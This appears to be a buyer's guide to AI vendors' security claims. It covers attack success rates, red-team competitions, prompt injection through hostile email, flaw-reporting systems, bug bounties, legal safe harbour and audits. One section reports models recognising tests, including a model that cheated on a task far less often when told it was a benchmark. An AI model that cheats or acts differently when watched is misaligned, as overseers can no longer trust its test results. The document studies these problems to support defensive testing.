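A useful baseline for an attack success rate comes from running the same attacks with the safeguards switched off. Anthropic did this for Opus 4.6 and found that its safeguards reduced the success rate at 200 tries from 78.6 to 57.1 per cent, so a patient attacker was still more likely to succeed than fail. The UK's AI Security Institute took the same approach in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), turning off OpenAI's cybersecurity filters to measure what the model would attempt without them.

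Testers also need a baseline for ordinary work, since an assistant that refuses every request would have a perfect security record. Anthropic sells one model under two names, Fable and Mythos, with stricter safeguards on Fable. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) notes that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of technical computer tasks, because cybersecurity safeguards interrupted unrelated tasks. Anthropic acknowledges in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable and Mythos, a developer's report on its tests of a new model, that its filters will block some harmless uses. A vendor that advertises a lower attack success rate should be able to say how much useful work was lost as a result.

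Majumdar and colleagues say that after red teaming, the organisation should track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix has not caused new problems. Without these steps, they consider red teaming just a performance. For an AI product, the record should also give the exact configuration tested and the number of tries.

A recent example is the testing of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release by SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants with different safeguards. With the outer filters off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, although earlier OpenAI models had refused them. SecureBio reported this on 30 October, four days after it got access. OpenAI supplied updated variants on 6 November, and the one without outer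 filters refused every such request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would not have revealed that the early model's own refusals were barely working.

The vendor should repeat the tests after every change of model, standing instructions or tools. A new tool gives an attacker something new to do, and a newer model is not always harder to attack. OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance get worse in GPT-6.2 and adjusted what the models refuse, but in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that this only partly solved the problem. Changing a setting can also affect how often attacks succeed. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks against Kimi K2, 30 per cent worked with extended reasoning switched on and 35 per cent with it off.

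Vendors can automatically rerun saved attacks on every release, a practice called regression testing. They should run each attack many times, because Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks often failed when repeated against the same model. Saved attacks also don't cover the new attacks that an added tool makes possible, so a major change calls for new adaptive testing.

### What recent tests found

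The largest sets of results come from public competitions run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants attacked agents that were built on 22 models and had simulated tools. They chatted with the agents and planted text in data the agents would read. The organisers hid the models' names. The sponsors included the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

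Dziemian and colleagues' competition, also on Gray Swan's platform, focused on attacks using planted text. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and broke all 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was broken in every scenario. OpenAI's GPT-5 models were among the more robust. The researchers later replayed 2,679 successful attacks, of which 45 per cent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16 per cent on the newer Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5 per cent on Opus 4.5.

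Three of the findings are relevant to the example firm's choice. Agents that call tools such as email, the group most like the firm's assistant, were the easiest to attack. Attacks on them succeeded in 4.82 per cent of attempts, compared with 2.51 per cent for coding agents. As in the 2025 competition, a model's robustness depended more on which company trained it than on its general ability, which was a poor predictor. One attack template worked, with small changes, in 21 scenarios and against nine models from different companies, so an attacker who finds such a template could use it against many products, even if they use different models.

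These figures are for bare models in a test environment, without a vendor's filters or limits. The attackers also had unusual advantages, since they could read the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the rates as an upper bound for a single exchange, and warn against reading them as measures of security in real use. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times in 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has also organised a three-week challenge against production agents, including the software around the model. Results from that challenge should be more relevant to buyers.

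Newer system cards report much lower rates for some uses. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5, no attack succeeded against its browser agent in 129 scenarios. On a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5 per cent for the earlier Opus 4.8. The main results differ a great deal in what the testers attacked:

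| Test | Target | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Competition (Dziemian and colleagues) | 13 bare models with test tools | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts |
| Replayed attacks (Dziemian and colleagues) | Gemini 3 Pro as a bare model | 16% of attacks |
| Computer use (SuperAlign) | Opus 4.6 without added safeguards | 17.8% with 1 try, 78.6% with 200 |
| Computer use (SuperAlign) | Opus 4.6 with Anthropic's safeguards | 57.1% with 200 tries |
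| Gray Swan's general test (The Decoder) | Opus 5 in the tester's scenarios, not a customer's product | 2.0% after 15 tries |
| Browser scenarios (The Decoder) | Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software | 0% across 129 scenarios |

The zero is impressive, but it is for Anthropic's browser agent. A vendor that uses Opus 5 for an office assistant gets the model but has to build its own protections around it. Some fixes are in the product and do not come with the model. For instance, when Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5, it found weaknesses in some areas of child safety and dealt with them largely by changing the standing instructions on claude.ai. A company that reaches the model by another route would need to write its own instructions.

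A product can also be easier to attack than its main model. When Fable's safeguards flag a request, they can pass it to a different model. In Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on this fallback model, according to paddo. A buyer who had read only about the main model's robustness would have missed this. The example firm should ask its vendor which models can answer a request, and whether the testers attacked all of them.

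A buyer should also check that a vendor's figures are for prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate tests for jailbreaks from a fixed set, jailbreaks over several turns and prompt injection. A vendor could quote a good result on the fixed set of jailbreaks to a buyer whose main worry is prompt injection through hostile email.

### Telling real testing from a list of prompts

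OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*, published in February 2026, is for organisations that hire AI red teams or buy testing software. The example firm is doing neither, but it can apply the criteria to any test summary it receives from a vendor. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* describes the criteria in some detail.

OWASP separates simple systems, such as chatbots that answer questions from company documents, from advanced ones that call tools, keep memories or work with other agents. The office assistant sends messages, so it needs the more demanding tests. Testers should check what the assistant does as well as what it writes, and should try to get it to use a tool the employee isn't authorised to use. If the assistant remembers earlier sessions, they should also test whether text planted in one session can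 affect what it does in a later one.

Good testing providers run reproducible multi-turn attacks, write tests for the particular product, and find problems that nobody had reported before. They have a person confirm the serious findings and explain what each would mean for the business. Warning signs include a stock library of jailbreaks presented as original work, promises of one-click testing or complete coverage, and reports that cover the model's text but not its tool calls.

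OWASP is also wary of scores that nobody can explain. A firm can't act on a rating of 94 out of 100, but it can act on the share of attempts that caused an unsafe tool call, provided the report states the number of attempts. Providers should keep logs that let them replay an attack step by step, and connect their tests to the vendor's release system so that the tests run again after changes. They should also say how long they keep the data and whether they share any of it with other model companies.

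A buyer can ask the vendor to go through a single serious finding under a confidentiality agreement. The vendor should be able to say where the hostile text entered the product, what action followed, how many tries it took, what the engineers changed and what happened on the retest. A vendor that had only run a packaged list of jailbreak prompts could not supply most of this. Such lists are still a cheap way to catch crude attacks and old faults that have come back, as long as nobody presents them as more than that. The buyer can also run a small trial, though with far fewer attempts and less access than a hired team would have.

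### How far a buyer can trust the results

Sceptics object that testers can only try attacks that somebody has thought of. Adaptive testing weakens this objection, because testers invent new attacks against the product at hand, but it cannot remove it. Nasr and colleagues argue that no experiment can prove that a defence is robust, and that the most a tester can do is try as hard as possible to break it and fail. Penetration tests have the same limit. A report of no successful attacks is therefore only as good as the effort behind it, and the vendor should disclose the testers' time, skills, computing budget and knowledge of the defences.

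Supporters can add that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers, as Majumdar and colleagues note, so a product that resists skilled testers should stop many of them. This reply is fair for most firms, but less so for one whose files would attract a well-funded attacker. Dziemian and colleagues, who have more data than most on how models fail, do not think training models to resist attacks is enough, and call for designs that restrict what an agent can do.

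Another complaint is that buyers cannot compare the results. Developers use different scenarios, numbers of tries and safeguards, and many leave out the details. VentureBeat compared developers' disclosures and found that Anthropic published success rates for 1 to 200 attempts and with and without safeguards, while its rivals published neither. This makes a frank developer look worse than a secretive one, because no rival in that comparison published an equivalent to the figure of 78.6 per cent for Opus 4.6. Even one company's results may not be comparable over time. Anthropic reported that its Sonnet 5 model resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, but based this partly on a new benchmark.

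Tests have good reason to change, because old attacks stop working on new models and a benchmark full of them would make every product look more secure than it is. Competitions that set the same scenarios for every model solve part of the problem of comparing results, and Dziemian and colleagues have released their test environment for others to use. A vendor can also run its old and new tests side by side for one release, so that customers can see how much of a change comes from the product and how much from the test. The firm needs to know whether the one or two assistants on its shortlist resist the attacks in its threat model, not exactly how every assistant on the market ranks, and it can ask those vendors to run the same scenarios.

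The objection that has grown most in 2026 is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. If a model behaves more carefully in a test than in normal use, the attack success rate reported to the buyer would be too low. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reports more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz adds that the older model was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without showing it in its written reasoning. He expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he treats an unchanged safety score as a sign that safety is getting worse.

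Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's awareness of being tested shapes a concrete choice. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored the transcripts. The judge found this effect in 43 per cent of transcripts from one set of behavioural tests for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The main criticism in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026) on the forum LessWrong, is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

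*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment which suggests that the effect can be large. In a task that offered a chance to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated 34 per cent of the time, but only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated 57 per cent of the time without it and 53 per cent with it. The experiment was a few days' work on one task, and its author calls it very tentative. It also measured a model cheating on its own initiative rather than obeying a hostile email, so the numbers do not apply directly to prompt injection.

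Defenders of testing have a partial answer. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, low attack success rates are less reassuring, but an attack that succeeds still exposes a weakness. Recognition also matters less for protections in the application code. If that code blocks every message to an outside address until an employee approves it, testers can check that the block works whether or not the model recognises the test. For protections that depend on the model's behaviour, the firm can ask its vendor to test through the ordinary product, using realistic mail and prompts that don't mention a test, and to compare the results with what the vendor's monitoring detects among real customers.

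## The view that AI flaws need their own reporting channels and legal protection

However carefully a vendor tests its assistant, outsiders will find flaws it missed. A researcher may find one by probing the product, or an employee may notice it doing something odd. Supporters of this view want these people to have somewhere to report flaws and no reason to fear doing so.

The fullest statement of the case is a March 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors. Longpre and one of the co-authors, Appel, summarise the argument in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*: outside researchers lack legal protection, and when they find a flaw they often don't know what to report or to whom. Many therefore keep quiet, or tell one developer and leave the others exposed. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* proposes a standard report form, disclosure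 programmes that accept more than security vulnerabilities, safe harbour for researchers, and a central body to relay reports.

Hiring testers doesn't fully answer this argument, because the vendor chooses them and sets their scope. The paper's supporters also want researchers without a contract to be able to take part. Its co-authors came from 24 organisations, including Google and Microsoft, so the idea has some support inside the industry. Some came from HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which run reporting platforms for companies and would gain business if vendors took the paper's advice.

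### What a flaw report should contain

The proposed form covers the system and the time of the test, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, the policy it violates, and tags that help the vendor decide what to fix first. For flaws in a model's output, Longpre and Appel also recommend measuring how often relevant prompts produce the bad output. A report that an assistant revealed a salary file on 6 of 50 attempts is much more useful than a screenshot of one success, because the vendor can repeat the test after a repair and compare the rates.

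Supporters of this view would also widen the scope of disclosure programmes. AI developers that run bug bounties often restrict them to security, which leaves no obvious place to report that a chatbot invents refund rules or gives dangerous medical advice. Air Canada, for example, would have benefited from such a report before a customer relied on its chatbot.

Many companies offer only an email address for reporting flaws. Longpre and Appel think this is inadequate because a researcher should be able to report anonymously and stay in contact while the vendor reproduces and repairs the flaw. The vendor also needs to sort the reports, which is difficult when each has a different format.

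### One flaw in many products

AI flaws can spread between products in two ways. Vendors that rent the same model inherit its weaknesses, just as programs that use the same software library inherit its bugs. Flaws can also transfer between models trained by different companies. For example, the attack template in Dziemian and colleagues' competition worked on nine such models. Ordinary software has no close equivalent to this second route, because programs that share no code seldom fail on exactly the same input.

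Suppose a researcher finds wording that gets the example firm's assistant to follow instructions in a stranger's email. The weakness could be in the vendor's code, in the rented model, or in most models of that kind. In the last case, dozens of companies need to know at about the same time, because once one of them announces a fix, attackers can try the same method on the others.

Researchers currently have to do most of this work. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* tells anyone who finds a vulnerability affecting several AI services to report it separately to each organisation. This at least permits wider reporting, but the researcher may not know which organisations are affected, because companies often build models into their products without saying so publicly.

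Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive a report, pass it to everyone who could help fix the flaw, and decide how long to keep it secret before publication. The recipients could include model developers, hosting services, app developers and government agencies. The CERT Coordination Center already does this for ordinary software, so the proposal would mainly extend that work to flaws CERT rarely handles.

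### How FLARE-AI works

Longpre worked with another group to turn part of the proposal into FLARE-AI, an open-source form they released in 2026. It produces one report and can send it to many recipients. Before designing it, they compared 12 existing reporting systems from AI developers, security bodies and AI incident databases.

The systems had little in common. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine had a route to public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. OpenAI's security form on Bugcrowd had 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Companies and coordinators that receive reports said they urgently need to know whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, but only Google's and the CERT Coordination Center's forms covered this. The researchers found little evidence that AI developers share reports with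 competitors whose models might have the same weakness.

Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the CERT Coordination Center. People who report flaws wanted a short form, but people who receive reports wanted a detailed one. Some of the security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found. They complained about ambiguous terms and questions with no "unknown" option, and the designers corrected both problems.

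The form's answer to the dispute over length is to show people only the questions that apply to them. It opens with three yes-or-no questions. One is whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing or sending such material can be a crime even for someone trying to report it, so a "yes" stops the normal submission and brings up directions to the proper authorities. The other two are whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. The answers sort the report into one of four types:

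| | Harm has occurred | No harm so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone could misuse it** | Security incident | Vulnerability |
| **No likely misuse** | Real-world incident | Hazard |

A report describes a vulnerability if the assistant can be tricked into forwarding files but nobody has yet done it, and a hazard if the assistant gives staff wrong information about their pension but nobody has acted on it.

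The FLARE-AI form has only six compulsory fields, and its longest version has 30. When the reporter names a product, the form shows the vendor's relevant policies and suggests where to send the report. The reporter can just download the finished file, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. FLARE-AI then sends the report by a direct connection or by email, in a format that other organisations' software can read. It can convert reports for the CVE system and databases of AI flaws. By default it keeps no copy, since a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

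FLARE-AI is better at sparing reporters from filling in ten forms than at getting ten companies to act. Some reports still go to a company's ordinary email address, where they can wait as long as any other message. The system sends a report to the developer of the model that the reporter names, but it has no list of every vendor that rents that model. The example firm's vendor might not hear about the report unless the model company tells it. A buyer can ask whether the vendor's contract with the model company requires such notices.

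Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, but list this as future work. Several organisations that helped design it have promised to connect their systems to it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, welcome FLARE-AI as a first step but point out that it depends on AI companies choosing to engage.

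### What a good disclosure policy contains

A vendor can publish a good policy without waiting for a central body. It can handle reports with the same steps as for ordinary software, but the policy has to specify several things that ordinary policies can leave vague.

A vendor's disclosure policy should name the products it covers and the kinds of flaw it accepts, including prompt injection, jailbreaks and harmful errors that occur without an attacker. It should also give an address for reporting anything it excludes. As of May 2026, Anthropic's public bug bounty policy limits rewards to vulnerabilities in the company's infrastructure and code, and gives a separate email address for jailbreaks and other safety problems.

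Customers can also learn from a vendor's exclusions which risks it expects them to manage. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a mode in which it edits files without asking. Other software on the computer may then run those files, and Anthropic considers this the responsibility of the user who switched the mode on.

**Evidence.** Because behaviour varies, the policy should state how many attempts a reporter needs to make and how often the attack must work. For its safety bounty, OpenAI (2026) requires that a prompt injection succeed at least 50 per cent of the time. This threshold is clear and saves the company from investigating accidents that nobody can repeat, but it's high for a security flaw. It would exclude an attack that works 20 per cent of the time, even though an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at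 least once. A better rule would accept any success rate that the reporter can demonstrate over a stated number of attempts, and use that rate to help set the severity.

**Severity.** The usual 0-to-10 scale suits an attack that steals a customer's email. It's harder to apply to a jailbreak, where the damage depends on what the model then helps someone to do. In a draft scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks, Anthropic and its partners score four things:

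- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available;
- how many different tasks it works on;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily an attacker could find out about it.

The total gives a provisional level from 0 to 4. Staff can raise that level if the scores seem too low for the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell would have scored highly in December 2021, but it would score zero now because every scanner can find the vulnerability.

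A published scale lets an outsider check whether a vendor has graded a report fairly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that AI companies often grade jailbreaks by private rules and have an incentive to play them down, because the companies like to advertise models that resisted outside testers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent expert to hear appeals.

**Response times.** Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and to evaluate and address vulnerabilities "promptly", which sets no deadline that a researcher or customer could check. A vendor may not be able to promise a repair date for a weakness in a model it rents, but it could promise a decision on the report and a date for the next update.

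The policy should say when the reporter may publish and whether they may warn other affected companies in the meantime. Anthropic's terms differ between programmes. Under its ordinary bug bounty, researchers must wait for written confirmation before disclosing a vulnerability, but they are free to report similar ones to other organisations. Participants in its bounty for biological jailbreaks sign a non-disclosure agreement and can't reveal even a resolved jailbreak without permission.

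Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that agreements like this go beyond what safety requires, and they read OpenAI's terms for its biological jailbreak bounty as covering all findings. They accept that prompts and harmful outputs should stay secret, but would let researchers describe their findings in general terms once the flaw is fixed, and tell governments and other affected companies before then. Because flaws can transfer from one vendor's product to another's, a researcher who has signed such an agreement may be unable to warn the second vendor without breaking a promise to the first.

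The policy's legal terms matter as much as these rules, because a researcher who fears a lawsuit may never get as far as reporting.

### The scope and rewards of current programmes

The largest AI companies have several programmes each, with very different terms. Rewards change often, so the dates matter.

OpenAI raised its security bounty rewards in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the midpoint of the reward range for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average. A critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT now earns up to $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Clear reports earn more, since a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate the fault.

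OpenAI's safety bounty, which opened on 25 March 2026, accepts reports of problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities. These include prompt injections that take over a user's agent, agents that take harmful actions, and leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information. The same teams sort reports for the safety and security bounties, and can move a report from one programme to the other. Jailbreaks are out of scope, except in occasional private campaigns on subjects such as biological risk. OpenAI may also reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a definite fix.

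Google opened a dedicated AI programme in 2025. SecurityWeek reported a top reward of $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, while the German news site heise online put the maximum for a particularly dangerous flaw at $30,000. Google sorts prompt attacks into four categories and accepts reports in three, sending complaints about harmful content elsewhere. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports more than $17 million in rewards to over 700 researchers across all its programmes that year.

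| Programme | What it covers | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty (November 2026) | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's software | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI safety bounty (March 2026) | Prompt injection, harmful agent actions, leaks of proprietary information | $7,500 |
| Anthropic bug bounty (May 2026) | Vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code | Varies |
| Anthropic model safety bounty | Jailbreaks that reveal detailed information on biological threats across many questions | $35,000 |
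| Anthropic cyber jailbreak programme (2026) | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 that unlock help with cyberattacks | None |
| Google AI programme (2025) | Attacks on AI features that change accounts, steal data or cause other listed harms | $20,000 to $30,000 |

The figure for OpenAI's safety bounty comes from Quinn. The figure for biological jailbreaks comes from Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which requires an application. Microsoft, whose Copilot assistants compete for the example firm's business, also runs an AI bounty.

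For the example firm, the most relevant flaw is a prompt injection that steals files. OpenAI's advertised maximum for reporting one was $7,500, a fraction of what it pays for the worst faults in its ordinary software. Google offered up to $15,000 for stealing sensitive data from its main products. Prompt injections are probably easier to find than a way into a well-defended server, so the lower rewards don't necessarily mean that the companies care less about them. But a skilled researcher choosing between the two has a financial reason to work on the server.

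Of the programmes that deal with jailbreaks, Anthropic's unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks has the most open terms. Anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement, report the same jailbreak to other vendors, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to political pressure. Days after Fable 5 launched, the US government had shut down access to it over an alleged jailbreak, so Anthropic badly needed to show that it could deal with reports.

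The claim that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak involving biological or similar weapons is overstated. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for the public to submit jailbreaks on biological threats. The complaint applies better to companies that offer only a general safety address or a thumbs-down button.

None of these programmes replaces one run by the example firm's own vendor. Anthropic and OpenAI pay for reports of faults in their own products. If the fault is in how a smaller company's product searches a customer's mail or connects to a messaging tool, that company has to receive the report and fix the fault.

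### How contracts and the law deter testing

Testing an AI product without an invitation can breach the vendor's terms of service, which often prohibit "reverse engineering" or automated data collection. Read broadly, these terms could cover ordinary safety research. Probing for harmful output can also break the usage policy, even if the tester only wants to report it. The vendor can then close the tester's account, which may end the research immediately. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to close researchers' accounts.

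Anti-hacking laws pose a more serious risk. They generally prohibit accessing a computer without permission, and a researcher who has broken the terms of service may not know whether they still have permission. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. But Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". For instance, a researcher testing whether a hiring assistant favours men is looking for a harmful flaw, but not a security vulnerability. The policy also applies only to prosecutors, so a vendor could still sue.

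In 2024, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposed that vendors promise a legal safe harbour and a technical one, which would protect researchers from losing their accounts. Both would cover all kinds of flaws, including output that the terms of service forbid.

HackerOne (2026) launched a standard text in January that any of its customers can adopt. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* protects good-faith work on "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which is wider than security. A vendor that adopts it promises:

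- to exempt the research, on a limited basis, from terms of service that would interfere with it;
- not to sue or report the researcher, including for getting around technical protections;
- to make known that the research was in good faith if someone else takes legal action and the researcher asks for help.

The researcher must avoid harming people and must use the findings mainly to improve safety or security. The protection may not cover taking sensitive data, copying the system to build a competitor, or demanding payment before revealing a flaw.

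The text binds only the vendor that adopts it, which leaves a serious gap for products built on another company's model. If the example firm's vendor adopts the text, a researcher can safely test the vendor's own code, but every hostile prompt also reaches the model company, which has made no such promise. The vendor also can't stop a prosecutor or another customer from taking action against the researcher. The exemption from the terms of service removes the usual grounds for closing an account, but the text lacks the Knight proposal's explicit promise against bans.

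HackerOne explains that a vendor can also adopt the text without changing which products its programme covers. It argues that a vendor shouldn't decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and shouldn't withdraw protection later. Anthropic's bug bounty policy protects researchers who act in good faith "in our sole determination", although it generally presumes good faith from those who follow its rules. A cautious researcher would prefer HackerOne's version, because researchers need the protection when a vendor disputes their good faith.

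Before relying on a vendor's promise, a buyer should check whether it covers AI behaviour as well as ordinary security, and whether the model's developer has made a similar promise. If the buyer hires its own testers, they need permission from the vendor and the developer.

### The costs of an open channel

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute support public programmes for reporting ways around AI safeguards. Their joint work, published in September 2025 as the AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, examines how far ordinary disclosure practice can help. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they warn that sorting and managing reports can take a lot of effort, and that a developer needs sound basic security first. They advise developers to review their safeguards internally and deal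 with the weaknesses they find before inviting public reports. They also want programmes to have a clear scope and reports to be easy to track and reproduce.

This advice recognises the main objection to a wide scope, that it brings in reports nobody can act on. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives practical reasons for excluding jailbreaks. Most affect only the user's own session, so it's hard to say who is harmed. It's also hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same, which causes disputes in a programme that pays only the first reporter. Google has argued elsewhere that such problems need long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

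By 2026, according to SecurityWeek, a surge of AI-assisted reports had overwhelmed some organisations, and the Internet Bug Bounty, which pays people who report vulnerabilities in widely used software, had paused new submissions. Anthropic requires a working demonstration and may close theoretical reports that an AI wrote. A small vendor that invited every complaint about its assistant's answers could easily miss a report about a stolen file.

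The objection applies more to paying for reports of every kind of flaw than to accepting them. A vendor can accept a short report of any flaw, sort it with a few questions as FLARE-AI does, and pay rewards only for the kinds it can repair. Reports too vague to act on individually may also show a pattern together. If 40 customers complain that an assistant misstates their contracts, the vendor has stronger evidence of a recurring fault than one complaint would provide.

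Publication is the harder problem. When a vendor publishes a vulnerability in ordinary software, customers can install the fix. A jailbreak may have no complete fix, and the same prompt may work on a competitor's unpatched model, so publishing it could give attackers a method that works against several products. Anthropic's draft severity scale reflects this risk by giving jailbreaks that are already public the highest score for how easily attackers could find them.

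Permanent secrecy has its own dangers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that some researchers who refuse to sign non-disclosure agreements publish their jailbreaks on social media before anyone can respond. Secrecy also prevents buyers from knowing how many serious reports a vendor has received. Vendors may be content with that, and legal scholars have warned that fear of being sued can discourage them from recording risks at all.

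A vendor can disclose the type of flaw reported, the products affected, its severity, how long the repair took and whether the attack still sometimes works, without publishing the exact prompt. The prompt can stay with the affected companies. The example firm doesn't need it for most purposes, but does need to know if strangers' emails can still make its assistant send files, because it may then want to switch off the messaging tool.

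## The view that independent audits and certificates should settle the matter

A vendor decides which of its test results to publish and how to grade the flaws that people report. Supporters of independent audits want an outside examiner to take over part of that job. The examiner would inspect the product with access that customers don't get and certify the result for all of them.

Much of their case is about cost. Suppose the example firm's vendor has 500 business customers, and a thorough test of the assistant costs $50,000. If every customer paid for one, they would spend $25 million in total to answer much the same question, and the vendor would have to let 500 teams attack its systems. A single audit would cost far less. The auditor could also read source code, incident logs and other customers' complaints, which a vendor has good reason not to show a customer. Lenders already rely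 on audited accounts instead of sending their own staff to count a borrower's stock.

The saving is only worth having if the auditor can see enough to reach a sound judgement, and actually does the work.

### What auditors can learn from different kinds of access

Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued for inside access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Many outside evaluators of AI systems had only black-box access, like the example firm with its trial account. An auditor with such access can show that a failure exists, but may miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger, and usually can't tell what caused the ones they find.

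An auditor with white-box access can examine the model's weights and use them to calculate how small changes to an input would alter the probability of a harmful output, which makes the search for attacks much faster than trial and error. They can also train the model a little further to find out whether it still has an ability that it normally refuses to use. Casper and colleagues add what they call outside-the-box access, which is information about how the company built, tested and deployed the system.

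| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could establish about the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | That a particular hostile email works, and how often |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to each token | Which failed attacks came close to working |
| White-box | The weights, with freedom to run and modify the model | Whether a much harder search finds attacks that outside testers missed |
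| Outside-the-box | Code, test results, logs, incident records and interviews with staff | Whether the vendor left out bad results, repaired known flaws or has already lost a customer's data |

For auditing the office assistant, the vendor's internal records would probably be more useful than the model's weights. The vendor rents the model, so its auditor can't inspect the weights unless the model company agrees. But the vendor holds the application code, which determines what a hijacked model can reach, and the logs, which may show whether anyone has already hijacked it.

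Companies object that outside access could lead to the theft of weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work through a controlled interface, without downloading the model, or on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement. These arrangements make theft less likely, but the company still controls what the auditor sees.

By 2026, supporters were trying to define how deep an audit should go. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors use secure access to non-public information to verify what the leading AI developers claim about safety and security. Their four AI Assurance Levels range from a time-limited audit of particular systems (level 1) to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor (level 4). A scale like this would help buyers, because a vendor can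 currently call either a week of black-box testing or a year's work inside the company an "independent audit".

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so. The example firm may benefit indirectly if its vendor rents a model from one of these developers. But SB 315 doesn't require an audit of a smaller vendor's product, so the example firm will have to judge that product from the documents that vendors already buy.

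### What the common documents attest

| Document | What the examiner checks | How often | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Whether the vendor designed its stated controls suitably | On a single date | Whether anyone carried the controls out |
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether the controls were suitable and worked | Over a period, usually 3 to 12 months | Risks for which the vendor stated no control |
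| ISO/IEC 27001 | Whether the organisation has a proper system for managing information security | Every three years, with yearly checks between | How well a particular product resists attack |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether it has a proper system for managing AI | Every three years, with yearly checks between | How a particular model behaves |
| AIUC-1 | Whether an AI agent meets a list of requirements, including tests by outsiders | Every year, with new tests every three months | Versions and settings that nobody tested |

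The vendor pays for all of these.

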